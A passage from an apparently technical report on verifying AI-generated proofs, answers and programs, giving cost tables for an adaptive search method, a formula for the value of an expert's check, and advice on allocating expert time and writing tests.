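| Attempts generated by ADAP, average | 273.5 | 140.4 |
| Attempts checked by ADAP, average | 154.6 | 60.7 |
| Cost of a fixed plan that also solved every problem | 2.5 times ADAP's | 5.1 times ADAP's |
| Success of the best fixed plan at ADAP's cost | 74.4% | 88.0% |

Adjusting to each problem should also help when humans do the checking, but they can't use the same procedure. At 30 minutes a check, 155 checks would take an expert more than 77 hours per problem. ADAP would check fewer attempts if each check took longer, but it also stops at the first acceptance, which is safe only if the checker never accepts a wrong attempt. A person who accepts 5% of wrong attempts has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of the first 50 wrong attempts. Long searches therefore need an automatic check that makes almost no mistakes, and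 a person should see only a short list.

This example uses the invented error rates with a smaller budget. Suppose an expert takes 30 minutes to accept or reject a proof, a third of the average time in the step-by-step study by Pandit and colleagues. The expert reads attempts that passed the screen, and the system submits the first one the expert accepts. If the expert accepts none before time runs out, the system submits an unread attempt that passed the screen.

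| Expert time | Success, independent errors | Success, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| 30 minutes | 72% | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 79% | 67% |
| 120 minutes | 84% | 69% |

The first half-hour is worth more than the next hour and a half. Its value has a simple formula. Let p now be the share of surviving attempts that are correct, and let a and f be the shares of correct and wrong survivors that the expert accepts. Without a check, success is p. With one, the expert either accepts a correct attempt, with probability pa, or rejects the attempt and leaves another survivor with a chance p of being correct. Subtracting p from the new total leaves

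gain from one check = p(1 − p)(a − f).

In the example, shared errors raise f from 0.2 to 0.5, which cuts a − f from 0.65 to 0.35 and nearly halves the value of the expert's time. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the survivors are correct, so an expert helps little on a problem where nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong.

An expert can use the same formula to divide their time between problems. Suppose that 90%, 50% and 5% of the surviving attempts at three problems are correct, and that errors are independent. The first check adds 6, 16 and 3 percentage points respectively. Each further check on a problem adds the previous gain multiplied by the chance that the expert rejects an attempt, so a second check on the middle problem adds 8 points and a third adds 4. With two hours, the expert should make three checks on the middle problem, one on the easiest and none on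 the hardest. If checking times differ, the expert can rank the checks by gain per minute.

This assumes the system has the true value of p, but on a new problem it has to estimate p from the automatic scores. It also assumes the expert can judge all three problems equally well. *QEDBENCH* matched its 48 graders to problems in fields where they had published, and the grading still took more than 1,000 hours.

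### What is left for a person to check

On a final-answer problem with an answer key, a program can discard every attempt with the wrong answer, so a person only has to check the rest for invalid reasoning. If 8% of the attempts with the right answer have invalid reasoning, one check at the independent error rates adds about 5 percentage points, and if 30% do, it adds 14. During a contest there is no key. A vote can suggest an answer, but a person who assumes the most common answer is right no longer provides separate evidence. They may help more by comparing the best argument for the leading answer with the best argument for its closest rival.

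When programs have a complete set of tests, their scores are already known, so a person can only help decide which program to develop further. Yu and colleagues didn't measure that contribution separately. When only sample cases are available, the person can do more by writing tests than by reading code. A slow program that tries every possibility can supply correct outputs for small inputs, and a few inputs at the maximum size can expose programs that take too long. The person writes these tests once, and a machine can then run them on thousands of attempts. An error in the slow program would make the tests reject correct attempts on the same scale, so it needs careful checking.

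The person has the most work to do when the attempts are proofs, but a single check can sometimes apply to several of them. If five proofs rely on the same lemma and the person finds a counterexample to it, all five fail as written. If the lemma is true, the person can confirm it once and spend the remaining time on the steps where the proofs differ.
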